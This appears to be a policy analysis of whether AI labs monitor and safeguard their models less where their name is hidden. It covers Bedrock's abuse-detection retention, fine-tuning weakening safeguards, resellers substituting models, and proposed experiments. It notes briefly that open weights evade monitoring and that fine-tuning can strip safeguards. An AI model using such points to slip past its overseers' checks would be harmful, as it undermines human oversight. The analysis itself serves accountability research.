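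| Model on Bedrock | What Amazon stores to detect abuse | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proprietary models | Requests and answers that a filter flags, for up to 30 days | None mentioned, apart from suspected child abuse images |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Amazon's staff may review flagged traffic |
| Four of OpenAI's open-weight models | Nothing under the rule for OpenAI's other models | None mentioned, apart from suspected child abuse images |

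Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention on the OpenAI models, and some have it temporarily on Fable. For every model, Amazon may run automated checks for misuse and for images of child sexual abuse.

Amazon watches Fable most closely, which fits Anthropic's policy of monitoring its most capable models wherever it sells them. Amazon watches the open-weight models least, perhaps because monitoring them achieves less. A fraudster can avoid Amazon's checks by downloading the same model and running it elsewhere.

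A safeguard on Bedrock may still fail to reach the person misusing the model. If Amazon suspects a violation, it can email the account holder for an explanation and suspend the account if nobody replies. For a white-label product, the account holder is usually the company that makes it, so stopping that person depends on the company. Amazon doesn't share the stored text with the lab, so the lab can't examine the case itself.

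### Checks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, and the fine-tuned model usually carries the customer's product name. If labs neglect the routes where their own names don't appear, fine-tuned models are a likely place to find that neglect.

A lab that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the customer's training data, run safety tests on the finished model and monitor how people use it. Screening can catch openly dangerous data, but it will miss data that looks harmless but weakens the safeguards. Testing the finished model should catch more. If the original model answered 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the fine-tuned version answered 80, the lab could refuse to run the new version, even if it found nothing wrong with the data.

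Filters that are separate from the model give further protection, because the customer's training doesn't change them. They can still block a dangerous answer that the weakened model produces. None of these checks works on weights that a customer has downloaded.

Safety checks on fine-tuned models cost money and can annoy customers, and a user of the finished product can't tell whether the lab ran them. Labs could show how careful they are by publishing how many fine-tuned models they tested, how many they rejected, and how much the safety scores changed.

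### What the unofficial resellers sold

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for unofficial resellers in code published with academic papers. They found 17, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time their paper came out.

The team tested three popular resellers in depth, buying access to eight models from each. They used a fingerprinting tool that compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match wasn't the model the reseller claimed to be selling.

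| Closest match | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| A small model from another developer | 4 |
| A newer or larger model from the same lab | 4 |
| Another DeepSeek model, in two cases without the reasoning the customer had paid for | 3 |

Only some of the failures look like a reseller saving money by substituting a cheaper model. A customer who asks for GPT-5 mini and gets GPT-5 may even have a better model than expected. Paying more did not guarantee that customers got the model they requested. One reseller charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash but returned answers that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

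Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six services that they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was answering. It missed a substitution 5% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that 3% rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, so chance doesn't explain 11 alarms.

Individual matches are less certain. Two services sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse. The resellers may have used GLM-4-9B for only some requests, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

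A service can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored 37% on medical exam questions through them, compared with about 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money.

A fingerprint can show which model probably answered during the test. It can't prove that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, detect a very good imitation, or show which model will answer later. The results also don't extend to the other 14 resellers, which the team didn't test in depth.

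Models accessed through resellers gave more harmful answers in some tests and less harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful ones. Under one kind of attack, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI, both very low. Under another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers.

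The resellers may have scored lower because their models were weaker or less careful, and so less useful to a fraudster, rather than because they had better safeguards. And since the lab didn't set up these services, a difference in either direction is weak evidence of whether it neglects routes the public can't see.

Model substitution by resellers could still affect the lab's reputation. A researcher who tests "GPT-5 mini" through a reseller may unknowingly publish results from a different model, and OpenAI will get the credit or the blame. The study left out authorised channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so it is not evidence that they substitute models too.

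### Reasons that have nothing to do with reputation

Developers often need a model that behaves differently from the lab's app. Software for a poisons hotline has to provide information about fatal doses, and a tool that summarises tax letters doesn't need instructions about elections. If a lab applied all of its app's rules to its API, some products would stop working properly.

Labs sometimes relax safeguards for customers they have checked. One Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists access to models with fewer restrictions on biology. Some organisations that test models before release get versions with weaker safeguards against hacking. After incidents in the systems of such organisations, Anthropic asked all of them to commit to a set of safety practices, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A lab that only wanted to save money out of public view would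 have little reason to verify these users first.

The cases here suggest that safeguards against the worst misuse are more likely than others to apply across routes. For example, Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 originally applied on every platform, while its new instructions on voting advice were for Claude.ai. But a lab that cared only about its reputation might make the same choice. If a model helped somebody build a weapon, investigators would try hard to find out whose it was, whatever name was on the product, while nobody is likely to do that for a model that gave a wrong voter registration deadline.

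### How to isolate the effect of visibility

Researchers could begin by finding out how much of the gap comes from the app's own features. They would put the same 500 voting questions to the same version of a model through the lab's app, through the API with the app's instructions and search tools added, and through the API without them. These invented results show how they might read the answers:

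| Route | Wrong answers if the app's features explain the gap | Wrong answers if something else does |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's app | 50 | 50 |
| API with the app's instructions and search | 55 | 150 |
| API alone | 160 | 160 |

In the first case, any developer could fix the problem by copying the app. In the second, the lab may be running a safeguard in its app that it doesn't offer to developers. Neither result would show the lab's motive.

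To test whether a lab enforces its rules less strictly on products that don't show its name, researchers could open 200 developer accounts for almost identical chat products. They would tell the lab that half of the products, chosen at random, will display its name and that the other half won't. They would then send the same minor violations of the lab's rules from every account. If the lab warned or closed 60 of the 100 accounts for products said to display its name and only 40 of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

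The lab's senior managers would have to approve the experiment, because the accounts would be breaking its terms, but the staff who enforce those terms shouldn't know about it. The accounts should also spend the same amount each month, because a lab may watch its large customers more closely, or be more reluctant to close their accounts, whether or not its name is on the product.
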